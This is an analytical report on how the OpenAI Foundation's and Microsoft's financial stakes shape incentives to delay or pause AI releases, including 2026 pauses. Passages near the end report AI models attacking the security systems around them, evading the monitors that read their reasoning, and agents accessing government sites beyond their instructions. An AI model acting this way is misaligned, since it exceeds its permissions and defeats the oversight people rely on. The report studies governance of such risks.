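A month's delay costs very little if customers wait. If OpenAI has sales of $10 billion a quarter and the new model would raise them by 10 percent, a month's delay would cost about $330 million in sales. Even if the Group's value fell by the full amount, the Foundation would lose about $75 million and Microsoft about $78 million. Microsoft would also receive up to $67 million less in revenue share and sell a little less computing.

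The delay costs much more if it makes OpenAI fall behind its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. They compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. On these assumptions, falling one month behind two equal rivals lowers a laboratory's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent and its expected value by about 2.5 percent. At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would lose $21 billion, including $4.7 billion from the Foundation's stake and $4.9 billion from Microsoft's.

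Those amounts are probably too high for one late product, because the month in Gan's calculation applies to a laboratory's whole research program. Gan also chose the inputs to fit a scenario rather than estimating them from market data. But a short delay could cause lasting losses if customers who switch find it hard to return. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists switching costs among the advantages of moving first, along with access to data, hardware and talent.

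OpenAI can lower the cost of a delay by releasing a model in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyzes releases of models that could help both attackers and defenders in computer security. Giving defenders the model first leaves attackers one generation behind, and the benefit depends mainly on how much more capable the new model is than the old one. A staged release could give the Foundation much of the safety benefit while OpenAI keeps some of the sales. The two shareholders' interests mostly align in this case, since neither loses much unless customers leave.

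### Cutting training compute

A cut in the computing power used to train new models can hurt Microsoft without hurting the Foundation. Suppose OpenAI rents $2 billion less from Azure, and its market value stays the same because investors think the savings make up for slower progress. The Foundation loses nothing, but Microsoft loses its profit on $2 billion of sales, which would be $0.7 billion at a margin of one-third and $1.3 billion at two-thirds.

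Investors might welcome the cut in spending. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had promised to spend more than $1.15 trillion on infrastructure from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to a PitchBook analyst quoted by om.co. Its annual revenue at the time was roughly $25 billion. If lower spending made OpenAI more likely to survive, the Foundation's and Microsoft's shares would both gain value. Microsoft would need the Group's value to rise by about $3 billion to $6 billion to make up for its lost profit on cloud sales.

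The shareholders would disagree less if OpenAI cut its purchases from suppliers other than Azure. OpenAI also planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business. Cutting those purchases would not reduce Azure's sales. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure also limits Microsoft's loss from a cut in Azure purchases, because OpenAI might have to buy later what it does not buy now.

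OpenAI could also keep renting the same chips but use them differently. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from the development of more capable models. In Gan's baseline, customers lose less if it comes from development once development uses more than about 64 percent of a laboratory's computing power. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers.

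If OpenAI's spending is similar, it could move chips from training to safety research with little immediate loss of sales. Microsoft would still be paid for Azure, and its revenue-share payments would barely change. Both shareholders would then lose mainly from slower progress. That loss need not be large, because in Gan's model of racing laboratories, halving computing power for capability research lengthens an 18-month development period by only about four months.

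### Delaying a release just before a listing

The Foundation may have a stronger financial reason than Microsoft to avoid a delay to a model release just before OpenAI lists on the stock market. The Foundation needs cash for its grants and might sell shares in the listing. Microsoft doesn't need the cash, and if it sold shares it would owe tax on almost all the proceeds.

Suppose the Foundation plans to sell $25 billion of shares, and a safety delay lowers the price by 5 percent. If it sells the same number of shares, it receives $1.25 billion less, even if the price later recovers. If Microsoft keeps its shares and the price recovers, it loses almost nothing except through slightly more dilution, because the Group has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Their interests would be much closer if both sold similar amounts or if the price never recovered.

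Selling restrictions should make both shareholders more cautious about rushing releases. Under a typical lock-up, they could not sell most of their shares for about six months after the listing. A rushed model might raise the share price on the first day, but if it caused an accident two months later, both would still own nearly all their shares. Their incentive to rush is strongest when they plan to sell shares in the listing itself.

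When news broke in June 2026 that OpenAI's listing might slip to 2027, shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell 13 percent, The Decoder reported. This suggests that a delay can be costly for an investor who expects a quick payoff. The Foundation would have to wait longer to sell, while Microsoft could easily keep its shares for another year.

A later listing might also make safety delays easier. Fortune (2026) noted that public shareholders would want to see quarterly results, which could complicate OpenAI's mission. Delaying a release by a month at the end of a quarter can move sales into the next quarter and make growth look slower, even if the company loses no customers.

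### Pausing alone or with everyone else

If OpenAI pauses alone, its shareholders bear the cost while its rivals continue. In one case in Gan's racing model, one of three laboratories cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 50 percent to almost nothing, while its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three followed the same rule, it would fall to 6 percent, so the lone pause achieves only 27 percent of that reduction.

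The 75 percent starting point is a pessimistic assumption, and Gan also reports results for 25 percent. The comparison matters more here than the exact probabilities. If OpenAI paused alone, the Foundation would lose a large part of its wealth, and much of the safety benefit would be lost because other developers would keep going.

Microsoft's hedges help most if OpenAI pauses alone, when customers can move to Anthropic and other rivals. Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026, after Anthropic's valuation jumped from $350 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). But this protection is small compared with the possible loss, since it would take about three such gains to cover the $9.9 billion loss in the worked example.

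If every developer pauses, OpenAI's value should fall less than if it pauses alone, because no rival gains on it, and the benefit to the mission is larger. Both shareholders should therefore usually prefer a joint pause, but Microsoft's support depends on the effect on its cloud business. Azure could lose training work from Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and Microsoft's Anthropic shares would no longer be much of a hedge. Microsoft would lose far less if the developers kept renting the chips to serve customers.

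Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government rule. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger grows as the leading firm's technology moves further ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Starting level with safety research, the firms earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing forever if:

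λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here λ is the constant yearly disaster rate that would reduce the firms' expected profits as much as racing does, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. At maximum speed, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at the yearly rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that growth by β.

For example, if racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety research advances at half the maximum speed, both firms do better by keeping pace with each other than by racing once λ reaches 10 percent a year. They may still race above that level, because each may expect the other to. If the danger is high enough, racing forever is no longer stable. Concealing new capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

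If the danger were that high, both of OpenAI's large shareholders would have a financial reason to support restraint. At lower levels of danger, the Foundation's mission would be the only strong reason for either of them to pause.

### Releasing a model that might cause a severe accident

Both shareholders favor caution when an accident would mainly damage OpenAI. Suppose a release has a 12 percent chance of causing an accident that halves the Group's value, for an expected loss of 6 percent. If a delay would remove that risk but otherwise cost 5 percent of the Group's value, waiting would make the Group about 1 percent more valuable (in the model, d is about −1 percent).

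Delaying a model release can raise OpenAI's share price and still leave Microsoft worse off. If the delay costs Microsoft $2 billion in other profit, the Group's value has to rise by about $8.6 billion, or 1 percent, for Microsoft to break even. A smaller rise would still benefit the Foundation but leave Microsoft with a net loss.

The Foundation's and Microsoft's interests differ most when a release would mainly harm other people. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage and bankrupting OpenAI. The expected damage to the world is $50 billion, so preventing it is clearly worthwhile for the Foundation, even if the delay lowers the value of its shares by $9.6 billion. Microsoft's expected loss on its shares is only about $2 billion, because shareholders usually can't lose more than their shares are worth. If Microsoft considers only those shares, it should oppose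 a delay that costs it $9.9 billion.

Microsoft has more to lose if the accident could also damage its other businesses. If a worldwide disaster would destroy both holders' wealth, Microsoft should, on financial grounds alone, accept the $9.9 billion loss when the delay lowers the probability of disaster by more than about 0.34 percentage points. The Foundation would need a reduction of about 5 percentage points, because the delay costs it 5 percent of its wealth. Without its mission, the Foundation would therefore be less cautious than Microsoft about a worldwide disaster.

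Microsoft also has its own customers to protect, since it sells products built on OpenAI's models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier may spend too little on safety because those businesses receive part of the benefit. Competition among the businesses generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Microsoft could therefore want more safety work than OpenAI finds profitable, especially if OpenAI pays for it.

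### How the revenue-share cap rewards early sales

The revenue share gives Microsoft a reason to want sales before the end of 2030, when the payments stop. That reason is weaker if OpenAI reaches the cap on payments sooner. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, which cites the technology publication The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion and OpenAI's estimated savings through 2030 at $97 billion. Those figures imply that Microsoft would have received about $135 billion without a cap, from about $675 billion of OpenAI sales.

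If OpenAI pays 20 percent of its revenue, it will reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. If revenue stayed at $10 billion a quarter from July 2026, OpenAI would pay about $36 billion by the end of 2030, just short of the cap. If revenue grew by 10 percent every quarter, it would reach the cap in the spring of 2029. Both calculations leave out payments before July 2026. If those count toward the cap, OpenAI would reach it sooner.

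Suppose a safety delay permanently costs OpenAI $1 billion of sales in early 2027:

- If OpenAI never reaches the cap, Microsoft loses $200 million of revenue share.
- If OpenAI reaches the cap in 2029 anyway, Microsoft receives the missing $200 million about two years late. At 8 percent interest, that costs it only about $30 million.
- If OpenAI had already reached the cap, Microsoft would lose no revenue share at all.

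Fast growth at OpenAI therefore brings Microsoft's interests closer to the Foundation's. If growth is slow, Microsoft would earn 20 percent of a sale made in December 2030 but nothing from the same sale in January 2031. The Group would keep the extra 20 percent, so the Foundation would gain slightly from waiting.

### How the warrant rewards both patience and risk

The Foundation's warrant for extra shares depends on the Group's share price after 15 years, in about October 2040. According to OpenAI, the further the price is above a set level on that date, the more shares the Foundation receives. A temporary fall in 2027 would not change that number if the price recovered by then.

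If the share price grew at the 16.6 percent a year needed for a tenfold rise, permanently losing one month of growth would lower the final price by only about 1.3 percent, while an accident that ruined OpenAI would make the warrant worthless. The warrant therefore gives the Foundation a good reason to give up some early revenue to keep the company healthy for longer.

The warrant also rewards large gambles. Suppose a cautious strategy would make the shares worth exactly eight times their October 2025 price in 2040, while a riskier one would have an equal chance of making them worth 16 times that price or nothing. Both average eight times, so an investor who holds ordinary shares and cares only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. The warrant pays nothing under the cautious strategy but has a 50 percent chance of paying under the risky one.

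Microsoft has no such warrant, so this effect gives the Foundation a stronger financial incentive than Microsoft to take risks. The Foundation's mission should outweigh that incentive if failure would harm the public as well as the company. The warrant is a bigger concern for ordinary business risks, such as borrowing heavily to build data centers, where the Foundation's directors may consider money.

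### What research on large shareholders adds

Economists call gains that one shareholder gets from a company and the others don't share "private benefits." In *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales compared the prices buyers paid for controlling blocks of shares with the market price. Across 393 sales in 39 countries, the premium averaged about 14 percent of the company's equity value, which suggests that private benefits can be large.

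Microsoft's cloud profit and revenue share are private benefits in this sense. With 23.3 percent of the Group, Microsoft would gain from a decision that earned it $1 billion elsewhere as long as the Group's value fell by less than about $4.3 billion. If it owned only 5 percent, that limit would be $20 billion. Microsoft's large stake therefore gives it a reason to avoid decisions that hurt OpenAI badly, but it would still give a dollar lost by OpenAI less weight than a dollar of its own.

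By the same reasoning, the Foundation could accept a fall of about $4.4 billion in the Group's value for a benefit to the mission that it valued at $1 billion. The other shareholders would bear most of the loss. To them, the benefit to the mission resembles a private benefit, although the public receives it and investors knew about the mission when they bought their shares.

Dyck and Zingales studied shareholders with control, which Microsoft does not have. The model therefore describes only what Microsoft would want. Microsoft can use its contracts to push for the release timing it prefers, but it cannot order a release.

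Research suggests that investors who own shares in competing companies may want those companies to compete less. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that shared ownership made US airline tickets 3 to 7 percent more expensive, though other economists dispute the result. An investor who owns part of every AI laboratory similarly gains little when one takes business from another, which could reduce the pressure to race.

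Gan's model can be used to roughly estimate this effect. It measures total catastrophe risk as a cumulative hazard, in which 0.01 is about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the model, a shareholder in only one of three racing laboratories should accept another month's delay if it lowers that hazard by at least 0.083, while an investor with equal stakes in all three should accept it for a reduction of at least 0.0025.

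Microsoft's position is much closer to the first investor's. If its $5 billion investment bought shares at a $350 billion valuation, it owns about 1.4 percent of Anthropic, compared with about 23 percent of OpenAI. Extending Gan's formula to an investor with those two stakes lowers the required reduction only slightly, from 0.083 to about 0.076. The Foundation has no known stake in a rival, so as an investor it has slightly more reason than Microsoft to want OpenAI to win the race.

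### What the model leaves out

B is the hardest quantity to estimate, and it can be negative, because a delay could harm the mission if it held back useful medical research or let a less careful developer take the lead. Two directors who both put the mission first could therefore disagree about the same release, and calculating share values would not resolve their disagreement.

The model also compares B with money. The law does not allow the Group's directors or the Safety and Security Committee to do this when they decide a safety question, so the model can show where financial pressure on those decisions might come from, but not how anyone should vote.

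The fall in market value, d, is uncertain too. The Group's shares do not trade on an exchange, so nobody can observe how a delay affects their price. Investors might also mark the shares down after the first delay but pay more for them after several if OpenAI's models proved unusually reliable.

Microsoft's gains from its license to OpenAI's models are also missing. Copilot, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, was earning $8 billion to $10 billion a year in the spring of 2026, by om.co's estimate. A late model can hold back improvements to Copilot, but a delay to ChatGPT could also help Copilot win customers. The net effect depends on whether Microsoft has another model good enough to use in the meantime.

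Finally, the model treats each holder as one decision-maker. Microsoft's cloud managers may care more about this quarter's Azure sales than about the value of its OpenAI shares. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, and some have business interests of their own. The employees and other investors who own about half of the Group may also press for faster releases, and employees can do so from inside the company.

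## What have the Foundation and Microsoft done when speed and caution conflicted?

In the clearest known conflict over a release, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public in India without the safety review that it and OpenAI had agreed on. In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, which left the nonprofit's board little choice but to bring Sam Altman back as chief executive.

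OpenAI has slowed down several times since the recapitalization, but its managers and researchers appear to have made those decisions. Neither the Foundation nor its Safety and Security Committee is known to have delayed, changed or stopped a publicly named OpenAI model since October 2025.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or use in further products. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the process well before any law required it and had used it on several models.

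In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for that review, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, summarized their findings. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then a director of the nonprofit, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

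The basic facts are well supported. Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. A Microsoft spokesman first told The New York Times in 2024 that the tests had not used OpenAI's models, then confirmed that they had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that nobody told its leadership at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. Altman's silence at the meeting would be a serious failing only if he already knew. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

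Microsoft could run this test without any votes because it already had the model and a search engine to put it in. The joint board had a procedure but apparently no way to enforce it. The Safety and Security Committee is in a stronger position because a contract lets it halt the Group's releases. It is not public whether a halt would also stop Microsoft from using the same model in its own products.

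The nonprofit's directors also had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch that November, according to Helen Toner, another director at the time. She said they "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Silicon UK reported. The directors therefore could not use their power over the release, though an earlier warning might not have changed anything, because OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview.

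Safety reviews were also fairly crude in those years. Toner testified in 2026 that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry," so there is no standard way to test them. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to the live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

### How Microsoft gained power without votes in November 2023

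The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nadella had no prior knowledge of the decision, he testified in 2026, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft had no vote with which to reverse it, but it had a large influence on what followed:

1. The board removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chair, and Brockman resigned the same day.
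2. Two days later, after talks about Altman's return had failed, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
3. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.
4. The directors agreed to Altman's return within five days of dismissing him. Toner, McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

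The board had the legal right to refuse. But it would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft would have employed the people who knew how to build OpenAI's models. Microsoft also had a license to those models and supplied the computing power to run them, so a team that moved there could have resumed work faster than at most other companies.

Employees who threaten to resign usually risk their income. Microsoft's offer removed much of that risk and made the threat believable. It also protected Microsoft, which would keep a working supplier if the board gave in and hire most of OpenAI's staff if it didn't.

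Employees had reasons besides Microsoft's offer to press the board for Altman's return. Many were loyal to him, and the crisis put at risk a deal in which they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The sequence of events is well documented, but nobody can say whether the staff would have forced his return without Microsoft.

The crisis was also not simply a dispute between speed and caution. The board did not accuse Altman of planning to release a dangerous model. Toner later cited the ChatGPT launch as one reason the directors felt they had no effective oversight of the company. Microsoft's most obvious interest was keeping OpenAI running, and no public evidence shows that it backed Altman to speed up a particular release.

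The Foundation could face the same problem today. No published term of the recapitalization would stop Microsoft, or any other company with enough money and computing power, from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff in a similar dispute.

### Microsoft's observer on the board

After Altman returned, Microsoft received a nonvoting observer on the nonprofit's board, who could attend meetings and see confidential information. An observer would probably have given Microsoft some warning of a decision like Altman's dismissal.

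Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, less than eight months after OpenAI announced it. Microsoft said that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer needed. It also had a legal reason to leave, since competition authorities in the European Union, Britain and the United States were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft's observer tried to speed up or delay a release. Microsoft probably lost little influence by giving up the seat, because it kept its license, its cloud contract and its right to approve a restructuring.

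### What Microsoft asked for in the 2025 restructuring talks

Microsoft's right to approve the restructuring gave it considerable bargaining power in 2025, because some of OpenAI's funding depended on completing it. Delays in the talks therefore put more pressure on OpenAI than on Microsoft.

Microsoft used this leverage to get its stake and new commercial terms. None of the published terms requires OpenAI to release models sooner or lets Microsoft delay a release for safety reasons. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, not Microsoft, insisted on stronger powers for the safety committee.

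Under one of the new terms, the nonprofit can no longer exclude AGI from Microsoft's license, which weakened a possible check on speed. Microsoft had good commercial reasons to want this term, since it was investing heavily in products that depend on OpenAI's models.

The final terms are public, but the two sides' earlier offers are known mostly from press reports. It is also hard to tell what the nonprofit itself wanted, because most of its directors oversaw the business that needed the deal.

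### Evidence from Musk's lawsuit

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 produced more evidence about money and control than about release dates. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Nadella testified for two and a half hours, much of it about the weekend after Altman's dismissal. Microsoft's lawyers told the jury that much of the dispute between Musk and Altman began before Microsoft was involved.

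Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman rejected the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity." He said OpenAI could raise the money it needed only by adopting a for-profit structure. If he is right, the need for money explains why OpenAI accepted a powerful investor, but it does not determine how much influence that investor should have.

Other testimony confirmed Microsoft's commercial interest. Nadella said that Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing early on and expected promotional benefits in return, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft corporate development employee Michael Wetter put the company's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion. Microsoft reported $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026 alone, so Wetter's figure presumably covers an earlier period.

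This evidence shows that Microsoft had a reason to want OpenAI to grow. That is much weaker evidence of pressure to release a model than an email or witness account would be. The India test remains the best-documented case of Microsoft putting speed ahead of an agreed safety process, and in that case Microsoft released the model itself instead of pressing OpenAI to do it.

### Has the safety committee ever stopped a model?

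The committee has delayed at least two releases, but OpenAI has not identified them. OpenAI had made it an independent board committee under Kolter in September 2024 (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

Shortly after the recapitalization, Kolter told the Associated Press that the four-person committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only with threats to human survival, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025). A badly designed chatbot that harmed people's mental health would also fall within its authority. Kolter would not say publicly whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality, according to Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter — and Why He Matters at OpenAI*.

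Kolter's later testimony about the two delays is the strongest evidence that the committee has affected the pace of releases, because he was speaking under oath and from direct knowledge. But the dates and lengths of the delays are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether either came after October 2025 or estimate what they cost.

Kolter's statement that nobody pushed back could also mean either that OpenAI's managers respect the committee's judgment or that the committee asked only for short delays that managers could easily accept. A long delay to an important product that managers were determined to release would be a better test, but no such case is public.

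### OpenAI's own pauses in 2026

OpenAI's most visible delays came in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks) on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

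On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* required this, since a model that reaches the critical level must have strong safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

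OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the critical level but that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Initially, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

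Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's safety tests. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. With its usual safeguards switched off, Sol tried this 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. The delay gave OpenAI time to add protections, although part of Astra's improvement may have come from training OpenAI had already done.

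OpenAI also accepted some known risks. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, it reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this justified a longer delay, so an independent committee should matter in such a decision.

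OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

On 28 September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to researchers' concerns, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model.

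### Who decided to slow down?

OpenAI's three posts about the summer slowdown and Astra's launch don't mention the Foundation or the Safety and Security Committee, and neither does the NPR report on GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee reviews models before release, so it presumably considered GPT-6 Astra, and it may have asked for changes in private. The public evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff decided to slow down.

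This is encouraging in one way, because it suggests that OpenAI's managers will accept delays without an order from the Foundation. But it is weak evidence of what the Foundation would do if the managers wanted to release a model that its committee considered unsafe.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It faced public criticism after the Hugging Face incident. It was also short of computing power, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people were using Astra so heavily, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that cannot serve more customers loses less by postponing its next model.

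There is no public sign that Microsoft objected to any of these delays. The delays do not seem to have hurt the company much, since its revenue from OpenAI rose sharply in the quarter that included both training pauses. Revenue might have risen more without the pauses, but Microsoft has not yet had to accept a delay that clearly reduced its income from OpenAI.

### Limits requested by the US government

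OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. The limit is not evidence of caution by the Foundation or Microsoft. A June 2026 executive order had called for a voluntary system giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to the same analysis, the result amounts to a licensing system.

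If OpenAI refuses a government request, it may face export controls or other measures that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft can impose. The Foundation's committee could add its own conditions to a release that the government had approved, but there is no public evidence that it did so for GPT-5.6.

### What Altman and Nadella said about slowing down

In September 2026, Altman supported developing the most advanced AI more slowly, while Nadella focused on testing and containing it. The debate began when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with rivals. Siddiqui notes that such an agreement might be hard to reach.

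Altman's support for a joint pause fits OpenAI's financial interests reasonably well, because a joint pause would cost the company less than pausing alone. OpenAI also acted alone that month by stopping training of its most advanced models and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, though these steps fall well short of a lasting slowdown. They are better evidence of its willingness to slow down than Altman's statement, because they had an immediate cost.

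Nadella backed "embedded evaluators," an idea that Amodei and Altman had also raised, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026). These outside experts would test AI systems from inside the companies that develop them. They could cause delays if they found serious problems, but supporting them does not commit Microsoft to slowing down.

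In October Nadella proposed an "emergency brake" that would let authorized staff stop an AI model in the middle of a task. In a post quoted in Prokerala's *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (2026), he wrote that companies should assume that a model "is compromised and contain it from the start." Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) adds that companies should not rely only on assurances from the developers of the models they use.

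The brake is one of seven rules for running models inside companies (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). It would stop a model already in use, whereas the Foundation's committee can stop a model before it reaches users. A good brake might speed up deployment, because customers would worry less about adopting a powerful model they could switch off.

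Nadella's advice that companies avoid relying on a single model for critical decisions also suits Microsoft's business, because Microsoft sells access to models from several developers. He was proposing safer ways to use new models, which is compatible with releasing them quickly.

Altman spoke as the Group's chief executive, though he is also one of the Foundation's eleven directors. If the Foundation took a separate position on the September call for a slowdown, it attracted little attention.

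## Does holding about as much as Microsoft weaken the Foundation as guardian of the mission?

The Foundation's large stake gives it a conflict of interest, but the similar size of Microsoft's stake adds almost nothing to that conflict. A safety delay would cost the Foundation the same amount however much of the Group Microsoft owned. It matters more that nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in the company it has to restrain, and that nine of its eleven directors also sit on that company's board.

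Critics often run together three claims about the stake:

- The Foundation has a financial interest in the Group. This is true, and it would be true of a much smaller stake.
- The Foundation's interest resembles Microsoft's. This is partly true. Both gain when the share price rises, but the Foundation has to spend its gains on charity, while Microsoft's gains belong to its shareholders.
- The two percentages are nearly equal. This is true, but it hardly affects what the Foundation wants.

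### Does the money help the mission?

OpenAI's main defense of the stake is Taylor's argument, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light*, that the company's success will pay for the Foundation's philanthropy. Critics answer that giving away money was never the nonprofit's main job, though several of them were arguing against OpenAI's earlier plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, accepted that the earlier plan might create one of the country's richest grant-making foundations but argued that the nonprofit would still be abandoning its purpose, which was primarily to control how OpenAI developed AI. Michael Dorff of UCLA's law school called OpenAI's charitable ideas commendable but said they should have no bearing on whether the nonprofit could give up its mission,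 according to *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit*. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, made the related point that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but that building it is not the mission.

The October 2025 structure answers much of this criticism, because the Foundation kept control and does not need any particular percentage of the shares to exercise it. But *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) reports that a group of AI experts and legal scholars objected again even after OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

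The critics' distinction between grants and control is still useful. If the Foundation exists mainly to control the development of AI, its wealth helps only as long as it does not make the Foundation worse at that job. Grants also could not make up for a serious failure of control. For example, $5 trillion of damage from an accident would be about 26 times the value of the Foundation's whole $190 billion stake.

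### How could the stake affect the directors' judgment?

The Foundation's plans depend on the share price. A 15 percent fall would reduce the value of its stake by about $28 billion, more than its initial commitment to health research and AI resilience. Hospitals, universities and charities that expect some of this money will also have a reason to hope the price doesn't fall.

Nonprofit leaders worry that the Foundation will serve the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." The coalition formed after OpenAI explored ending nonprofit control. OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics in litigation over the restructuring.

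Grants can help people and also earn a company goodwill. When OpenAI promised in 2025 to seek advice from community leaders, particularly in California, a former employee accused it of "pandering." California's attorney general was then one of the two officials who could oppose the restructuring. The Foundation's wealth might also unintentionally discourage criticism, since many organizations that study the risks of AI could hope for its support.

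Directors who serve on both boards could come to treat the company's value and the mission as the same thing. Taylor's argument makes this easy, because under it each commercial success is also a charitable one. The mission-only rule for safety decisions offers some protection, since it makes the size of the Foundation's stake legally irrelevant when the committee reviews a model.

But a rule about acceptable reasons cannot prevent wishful thinking. Suppose one team of testers puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 percent and another at 4 percent. A director who has spent months planning grants may find the lower estimate more convincing and vote for release without consciously thinking about money. The same could happen to a director who has no grants to plan but is proud of the company.

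The Foundation's directors have weaker personal incentives to seek profit than an ordinary investor. A charity has no owners to receive its profits, and its board members generally earn nothing extra when its investments do well. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) explains that economists have long considered this a weakness, because it gives a foundation less reason to run a company efficiently. It is an advantage for a charity that may need to give up profit, but the business ties of several shared directors reduce that advantage at OpenAI.

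### Does any large shareholder have a financial reason to prefer delay?

The Foundation and Microsoft usually don't gain financially from delaying a release, unless the delay prevents an accident that would hurt OpenAI. Anyone who wants a delay therefore has to rely on the mission, the law or the directors' personal judgment.

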